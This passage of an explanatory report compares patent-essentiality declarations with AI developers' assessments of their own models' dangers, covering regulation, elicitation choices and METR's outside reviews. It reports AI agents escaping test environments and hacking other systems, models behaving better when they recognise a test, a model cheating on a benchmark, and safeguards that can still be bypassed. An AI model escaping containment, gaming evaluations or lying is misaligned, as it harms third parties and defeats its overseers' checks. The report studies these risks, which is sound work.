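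In April 2023 the European Commission proposed a regulation that combined a register of standard-essential patents with essentiality checks, which the law firm Linklaters describes as random in *EU SEP Regulation battle escalates*. The European Union Intellectual Property Office would set up a "competence centre" to run the system. According to the European Parliament's history of the file, *Standard essential patents (SEP) regulation*, the proposal also provided for expert opinions on the total royalty for a standard, and for conciliation over licence terms in place of costly litigation. Because the package also dealt with price, a patent owner who could have accepted the checks might still have opposed it.

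The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee approved an amended text of the proposal in January 2024 by 13 votes to none, with 10 abstentions, and the full Parliament approved it in February by 454 votes to 83, with 78 abstentions. The amendments required evaluators to be qualified and impartial, and added a free advice service for small firms. But the Council, which represents the member states' governments, never adopted a position.

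In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (ip fray) quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that Europe "needs less bureaucracy", and adds that the bill was making no progress in the Council. Neither reason concerns the accuracy of the checks. In May nine governments, including those of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, asked for discussions to continue, but the Commission took its final decision on 16 July and published the withdrawal in October.

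On 14 November 2025, the Parliament asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the Commission's withdrawal. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026), the Parliament argues that the Commission ended the legislative process without legitimate grounds backed by "cogent evidence", and so intruded on the powers of the two lawmaking bodies. It also says the Commission ignored its concerns and failed to explain itself. Members confirmed the lawsuit on 25 November by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms its request for opinion from Court of Justice*. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that Wölken, a member of the Parliament, had already decided in July to bring a separate case over the Commission's lack of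 transparency.

*The European Parliament takes on the Commission over SEP reform*, by the law firm Marks & Clerk, cites a 2015 judgment that supports the Parliament's case. The court held that the Commission may withdraw a proposal but must support the decision with evidence that judges can review. The firm doubts that a victory for the Parliament would change much in practice. A revived proposal would presumably return to the same Council that had failed to agree on it. A literature search found no ruling in the Parliament's case.

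### The United Kingdom's consultation

The British government took up the question in July 2025, just as the Commission was abandoning it. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Consultation on Standard Essential Patents* (2025) proposed requiring owners to tell the office which of their patents they had declared to standards bodies. They would do so when the office granted the patent or, for patents from the European Patent Office, at the first renewal. Both the patent and the standard are usually settled by then, so owners would no longer have to guess. But the office would not check the information, and would publish it with a disclaimer about its accuracy.

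The office was more tentative about independent checks, asking whether it should offer essentiality checks itself, accredit an outside provider or leave the task to the market. People in the industry had told it that patent offices would be the most credible assessors. It also proposed a faster court procedure for setting royalties in cases where the two sides do not dispute essentiality.

The government mainly argued that small firms cannot find out which patents they need to license and cannot afford a legal dispute over them. It cited the case between InterDigital and Lenovo, which cost the two companies an estimated £31.5 million. Manufacturers elsewhere have also complained about over-declaration. Abe reports that Japan's car makers' association told a government committee in 2021 that 50 to 90 per cent of declared patents are not essential.

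Opponents replied that the existing system works. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *ICLE Comments, Standard-Essential Patents Consultation* (2025), said that substantial evidence contradicts the UK government's claim of "systemic issues". Mallinson (2025), in *UK intervention on SEPs including rate setting swims against the tide*, argued that the proposals contradict the government's promise to cut red tape and could undermine licensing practices that companies and courts have developed over decades.

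In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that the office was still analysing the responses (Parallel Parliament, *Patents*, 2026). In July the office delayed its reply again when the UK was about to change prime minister (Clarke-Williams, *UK govt's SEP, design consultation responses delayed due to political upheaval*, 2026). A literature search found no reply since then.

### Why owners use one system and avoid another

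It is rational for a patent owner to pay a pool €5,000 for a check and ignore Japan's €300 service. If the patent passes the pool's check, the owner gets a share of the royalties, and a failure stays secret. In Japan the owner could gain only a non-binding opinion on one patent out of many, and the original rules would have made a failure public. Pools are also better for licensees, who can read a pool's list without asking anyone. In Japan they had to open a formal dispute with a company that might sue them.

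Patent pools attract owners by letting them choose which patents to submit and by keeping failures secret, but this reduces what everyone else learns. If a pool lists 50 of a company's patents, an outsider cannot tell how many others failed or how many the company thought too weak to submit. Publishing failures and checking random samples would provide that information, but few owners with weak portfolios would volunteer for either.

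The compulsory checks in the Commission's proposal never began, so the proposal doesn't show whether they would work. It failed because governments could not agree on it, and it might have fared better without the provisions on royalties. A patent pool avoids this difficulty because it needs consent only from the owners who join. To check the other owners' patents, a government has to pass a law that some of them will oppose, and those who have over-declared more have more to lose from it.

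## What pressures shape AI developers' assessments of their own models?

Patent owners who are unsure whether a patent is essential to a standard usually declare it. An AI developer that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a reason not to declare the danger, because reporting that the model is not dangerous saves money. The developer rarely has to lie to reach that finding, since an assessment involves several choices that honest experts can disagree about.

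### Where a developer has a choice

In the invented system card from earlier, the developer of Tern 4 placed the model below its threshold for biological weapons. Before making that claim, the developer had to pick a threat and a test, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and set the threshold. It then had to interpret the results and decide how much to publish. The version history of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains real examples of most of these choices (Anthropic, 2026).

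A developer can meet its own security standard more easily if the standard covers fewer threats. Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in May 2025 the company activated the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. That month it also amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that some staff had expected the standard to cover even technical employees with authorised access. He thinks that would have been unrealistic in the time available. The narrower standard was therefore both convenient and defensible, and an outsider cannot easily tell which mattered more to the company.

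A quick test for dangerous capabilities is cheaper than a slow one, and if the model fails it, the developer has a reason to stop testing. But in biology, Anthropic (2026) reports in its announcement of the new policy, its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long trial that Anthropic supported in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

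Weak elicitation saves staff time and lowers a model's score. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 20 per cent of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while one who allows ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. In the same review, it reported finishing a round of tests three days late because its teams had been improving their elicitation. The deadline in its policy had discouraged thorough testing, and Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

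A developer also gains from a threshold that is hard to reach. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy. That is probably harder to reach than doubling productivity, because progress also depends on computing power, which does not double when researchers become twice as productive.

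When a result is ambiguous, a developer can avoid expense by concluding that the model has not crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had chosen the more expensive interpretation in biology in May 2025, when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic could afford the precaution in both cases, so neither shows how it would interpret an ambiguous result if the consequence were a long pause.

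Publishing a short summary takes less work than publishing the full record, and it also hides the other choices. Someone who reads only that Tern 4 is below the threshold cannot tell how many attempts the testers made or whether anyone had recently reworded the threshold.

### Why Anthropic replaced its policy

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its higher thresholds covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic had not fully defined the safeguards for these thresholds, but according to Karnofsky, people generally understood them to include protecting a model from theft by state-backed attackers.

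Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could plausibly have the protections ready by then only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore be extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good.

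Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He adds, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls".

His account is valuable because he worked on these assessments and the admission is awkward for his employer. But he was also arguing for a looser policy, and both parts of his statement help that argument. The pressure is a reason to change the policy, and his claim that it led to no bad decisions defends the assessments already made. Someone under pressure is also poorly placed to judge whether it affected a close decision. His statement is therefore good evidence that the pressure existed but much weaker evidence that it had no effect.

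*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, lists the same incentive among the justifications for the change. Reaching a high threshold would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its announcement of 24 February 2026. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

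The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The stricter link between capabilities and safeguards is now a recommendation. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a "roadmap" of goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself against. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report covering its models, including those it uses only internally. External reviewers must examine these reports in certain circumstances, though the models available in February did not yet require it. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it sees fit.

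Karnofsky expects the risk reports to be more honest because an unwelcome conclusion no longer has such severe consequences. This is plausible, since a developer then has less reason to avoid admitting a danger. But the admission also achieves less, because Anthropic can publish a report that finds high risk and still continue. Some pressure also remains, because customers and regulators can still react badly to such a finding.

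Critics were more concerned about the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment. He also doubts that such a policy would lead any leading AI company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, Anthropic would have dropped the old commitment once it became burdensome, after it had already distorted the assessments that were supposed to trigger it.

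### What the law now attaches to a self-assessment

California has backed developers' frameworks with legal penalties since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish and follow a framework. With each new model, they must also release summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

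The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exemption probably covers many errors resulting from the choices described above. If Tern 4's testers made one attempt per task and reasonably believed that was enough, the claim that the model is below the threshold could be wrong without being illegal.

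California penalises a company for breaking its own framework but lets the company set the thresholds, so a strict promise now carries more legal risk than a vague one. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic meets the legal requirements partly through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law does not necessarily bind it to everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

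According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exemption. Under the amendments, assessments of models that a company uses only internally are confidential, and summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. The office that will handle registration and incident reports made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler's (2026) *NYS' new AI oversight office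 gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act also calls for a safety framework. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

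The table compares the maximum penalties with the revenue of the smallest company that California counts as a large developer, about $500 million a year.

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | About 18 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | About 18 hours, then just over 2 days |
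| EU AI Act | Commission can impose fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 11 days |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, about every ten minutes. Suppose that finding Tern 4 above the threshold would delay its release and cost the developer $20 million in sales. The maximum fine for a false statement would not outweigh that loss, even if the state were certain to discover it. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring bad publicity, but the American fines alone are a weak deterrent. The European fine increases with the size of the company, so it remains significant for the largest developers.

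These laws also leave much of the judgement to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's law did not cover the hack, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened.

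### Pressures in the other direction

A developer that understates a danger risks being found out. Outside testers may discover after release what its own tests missed. Before release, the company's staff are best placed to contradict it.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had shown them to be hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back. The report does not show that either company had published a false assessment, and employees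 who talk to journalists may not be typical. But it told the public about doubts over unreleased models that outsiders could not have tested themselves.

California's law bars developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to journalists. It protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, though others still have California's general whistleblower law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed the protection, including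 by removing contractors.

New York's attorney general has asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices, anonymously if they wish, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its channels for reporting breaches of its policy.

Reputation can restrain a company even when nobody outside investigates. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it published a report explaining why it thought they were adequate. Karnofsky says that when colleagues later proposed changes, such as exempting a customer from the filters, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. He thinks Anthropic's old policy got most of its force from this potential embarrassment rather than from the threat of a pause. Reputation has this effect only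 when a company's claims are specific enough that outsiders would notice a change.

Liability gives AI developers a reason to test their models thoroughly, but also a reason not to put warnings in writing. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's SB 53, so anyone harmed by a model would have to rely on other laws. In such a case, a careless reassurance could count against the developer, and a written warning that the company had ignored could be even more damaging. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly objects that the law's ban on false statements will make companies find it safest to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This objection is stronger for interviews and blog posts than for formal assessments, because large developers have to publish summaries of their assessments.

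A company that wants regulation also has some reason to find its models dangerous, because the finding could support its case. Anthropic originally hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act, and it still hopes that publicising gaps in its safeguards will lead to better policy. OpenAI made political use of an actual failure when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

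But Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic could gain much by pausing on its own to raise the alarm. He expects that, in the current political environment, a pause would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. Whether a developer claims danger for political ends or to make a model sound powerful, the claim is most useful to it when it doesn't have to hold back a product as a result.

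### How the patent owner's incentives differ

The patent system and the new AI laws attach their costs to different statements.

| What the company does | Patent owner | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly declares an essential patent or a dangerous model | Keeps the right to enforce the patent and can seek royalties | May have to add safeguards or delay the release |
| Stays silent | May lose the right to enforce the patent | Up to $1 million in California for omitting a required assessment |
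| Makes an honest mistake | No penalty | No penalty in California if the statement was reasonable |
| Makes a knowingly false statement | No set penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California |

A true declaration is usually profitable for a patent owner, but it may be the most expensive option in the table for an AI developer. Unlike ETSI's rules, the AI laws penalise dishonesty, but they do little about an assessment that is honest and reasonable but too optimistic.

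Admitting doubt also has greater consequences for AI developers than for patent owners. A patent owner loses nothing by signing ETSI's cautiously worded form, but Anthropic's doubts about biological risk in 2025 required it to use stronger safeguards. At the higher thresholds, admitting similar doubts could have stopped the company's main business, so it had a strong reason to sound certain.

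## What happens when outsiders test AI developers' claims?

Outsiders have tested enough AI developers' claims to show how such claims can go wrong, but not how often. When outsiders rerun an ordinary benchmark, their score can be very close to the developer's. Tests for dangerous abilities have been less dependable, and in 2024 and 2025 some scores rose severalfold when testers gave a model better tools or credit for more attempts. Claims about safeguards and compliance are even harder to test, because many disputes are about what the developer promised.

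### Benchmark scores

GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions that many developers use to advertise their models. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes scores that rival companies reported for their own models, including 78.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 71.5 per cent for R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists 79 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, slightly above Anthropic's figure, and 69 per cent for R1, slightly below DeepSeek's. Two comparisons are too few to establish a pattern, but neither gap is large enough to mislead a customer.

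A developer has more influence over which score it publishes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the same questions rose from 78.2 to 84.8 per cent when Anthropic ran many attempts in parallel and used a scoring method to choose among them. Both scores are accurate, but only the first can fairly be compared with a rival's score from a single attempt.

Choosing among versions of a model has a similar effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be, on average, about two standard errors above the true level. A developer that publishes only the highest score therefore overstates its model's performance, even if it reports every vote accurately.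 The site's operators disputed parts of the study and defended testing before release.

In March 2026, Anthropic revised its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and lowered the model's scores on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. A better method of detecting cheating had found nine more answers that the model reached in unintended ways. Anthropic marked them wrong, and the score fell from 74.72 to 74.01 per cent. A second score, for several copies of the model working together, fell from 82.62 to 82.07 per cent. Corrections this small do a company little harm, but few readers would have noticed the errors if Anthropic had left them in.

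### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers have used RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems from METR, to judge whether a model could speed up AI research. Roughly, a model scores 0 if it doesn't improve on the solution it starts with and 1 if it matches a good human solution. In 2025 Google first reported a score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on five of the problems. It then recalculated the score by METR's method, which allows for several attempts, and got 0.73.

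Google corrected the table and the chart in its model card but not the text beside them, which still put the model at "roughly 10-30%" of expert performance. It also still concluded that the model had reached neither of Google's thresholds for AI research. One threshold required a model that could automate the whole research process, which five short problems could hardly show. The other required AI progress to accelerate substantially, for example to twice its earlier rate. Google had no dedicated test for this and answered "likely no" because the model's median performance on RE-Bench was poor. A score of 0.73 over several attempts weakens that argument, though it doesn't show the answer was wrong.

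Google measured programming skill more generously in the same card. On a software-repair benchmark, it let Gemini produce several solutions and choose among them. We would expect this from a developer that had reasons to find ability in one test and not in the other. But Google also disclosed evidence against its own reading, reporting that Gemini's best attempts at RE-Bench sometimes matched or beat the human solution.

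Anthropic's results on RE-Bench led to a similar dispute. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.24 on four problems, barely more than the 0.21 it measured for the previous model. A critic pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model on the same problems, so better testing had apparently raised the score more than the new model had.

Anthropic had warned in its system card that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, but it did not give METR's figure. A new scoring method alone seems to have raised Google's result almost fivefold, so some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51 may also come from how each side combined several attempts, rather than from weak prompting. Anthropic did not base its conclusion on RE-Bench alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23 per cent of a set of hard software repairs,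 below the company's threshold of 50 per cent. On a data-cleaning task it succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, which Anthropic described as below its threshold "but close to it".

The most dramatic comparison dates from 2024, and critics have often described it wrongly. Meta published a set of hacking tests that year, and its researchers concluded from low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), who work on Google's team for finding software flaws, thought the tests unrealistically hard. A model received a program's whole source code and had to reply with only the input that would break the program. It could not reason in writing, run the program or check its answer.

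Glazunov and Brand gave the models room to reason, a debugger, a tool for running code and an automatic check of each answer. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored on tasks that require overflowing a program's memory, where Meta had reported a score of 0.05.

| Conditions | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
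| With tools and room to reason | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement came from tools and reasoning, which raised the score to 0.71 on a single attempt, while twenty attempts without them reached only 0.20. Adding one sentence to the task telling the model to find and exploit a flaw also raised the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

The rise from 5 to 100 per cent is good evidence that weak elicitation can hide an ability. Critics later cited it as proof that Meta had underestimated its own models, but the model was OpenAI's, and Meta's researchers had made a general claim about language models. The result is therefore not evidence of whether developers are biased towards their own products. The test also overstated ability in a second group of tasks, where many programs had an easy way to crash that the test's designers had not intended. When Glazunov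 and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score over twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

These comparisons are now out of date. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of 94 models when it came out and now ranks 118th of 242. By METR's measure, it could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, while the best model can now complete tasks that take more than 17 hours. A developer in 2025 could point to the tests its model failed, but current models pass many of them.

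Outside testers have the same difficulty. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did so well that METR would have needed harder tasks to set one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement partly on a small amount of evidence from Anthropic, so the judgement was not entirely independent.

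### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger of Mythos?

In April 2026 some sceptics suspected Anthropic of overstating the danger of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had called the model a "leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests and had caused no catastrophe.

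Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was no better than GPT-5.5, or had used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The results therefore supported Anthropic's claim about exploitation, although several scores in the index came from the developers' own documents.

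The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably fewer false alarms and better assessment of which flaws were serious.

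Britain's AI Security Institute reported its own tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But the results were still improving when the model reached the institute's limit on computing, so they may understate what a patient attacker could do.

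Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills, and outsiders confirmed it in one. The case does not support the charge of hype, but it shows why claims of danger need checking as much as claims of safety.

### Disputes over safeguards and rules

An outsider can test a safeguard by trying to get round it. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way, although safeguards had improved and varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). That finding is compatible with a claim that a safeguard makes misuse harder, but not with a claim that it makes misuse impossible.

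Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* why it helps to test abilities and safeguards together. They asked four models questions about hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores on the questions would have missed this difference. Most developers at the time reported tests from before or after they added safeguards, but not both. The researchers did not have access to the models without safeguards, so they could only approximate the models' abilities.

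Model Republic, a newsletter, describes three disputes of a different kind, over whether a company followed its own rules. Its account draws on the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks broken safety commitments, so it presents the critics' case.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently over long periods. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company was relying on the model lacking an ability that it said it had no robust way to measure.

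The second dispute concerned Google, which had promised new risk tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In the same month it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, which scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked about new risk tests, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing tests applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. Even if Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, Google's first answer is weak, because it had promised new tests for any material increase in performance and the benchmark score had more than doubled.

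xAI had set the clearest rule of the three. It would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing the rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model built for programming. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent. Model Republic calls this an honesty rate, but it falls below the limit only if it is the share of lies. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone would give a margin of about three points either way, so a result of 49 per cent cannot establish that the true rate is under 50.

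xAI's own score contradicted its published rule, and the company answered by narrowing the rule. In the other two cases, outsiders would have needed internal records, or an agreed reading of the framework, to settle the matter. No independent body existed to rule on any of them before the release.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments that its models pose little risk. METR (2025) first reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic's team later said it largely agreed with the reviewers, though not with every concern. Three reviews from 2026 show how an outsider can accept a conclusion and still find the argument for it weak.

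| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough to detect misaligned behaviour |
| METR, May 2026 | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research | Agreed | The evidence in the report was inadequate |
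| METR, November 2026 | Low risk from automated research by the models of July 2026 | Agreed | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

In its March review, METR doubted the tests because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew about. METR also thought that several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. According to the full review, METR had seen an unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions.

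The May review was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility of a model that greatly speeds up AI research without completely automating it. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found the argument inadequate even with the changes Anthropic planned to make to the report.

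METR's confidence in the March conclusion also depended partly on Opus 4.6 having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Someone who had to decide on the day of release would not have had that reassurance. The situation is similar to that of a patent owner whose claim chart has a gap, where the patent may still be essential but the chart doesn't prove it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the only one of the three to question whether models had stayed within a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But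 after seeing a private version of the report and much other unpublished data, it thought the models could already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* without such access, using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not done so for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

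Most of these reviews examined a single company's arguments. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment, covered the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies volunteered.

### Misbehaviour that came to light

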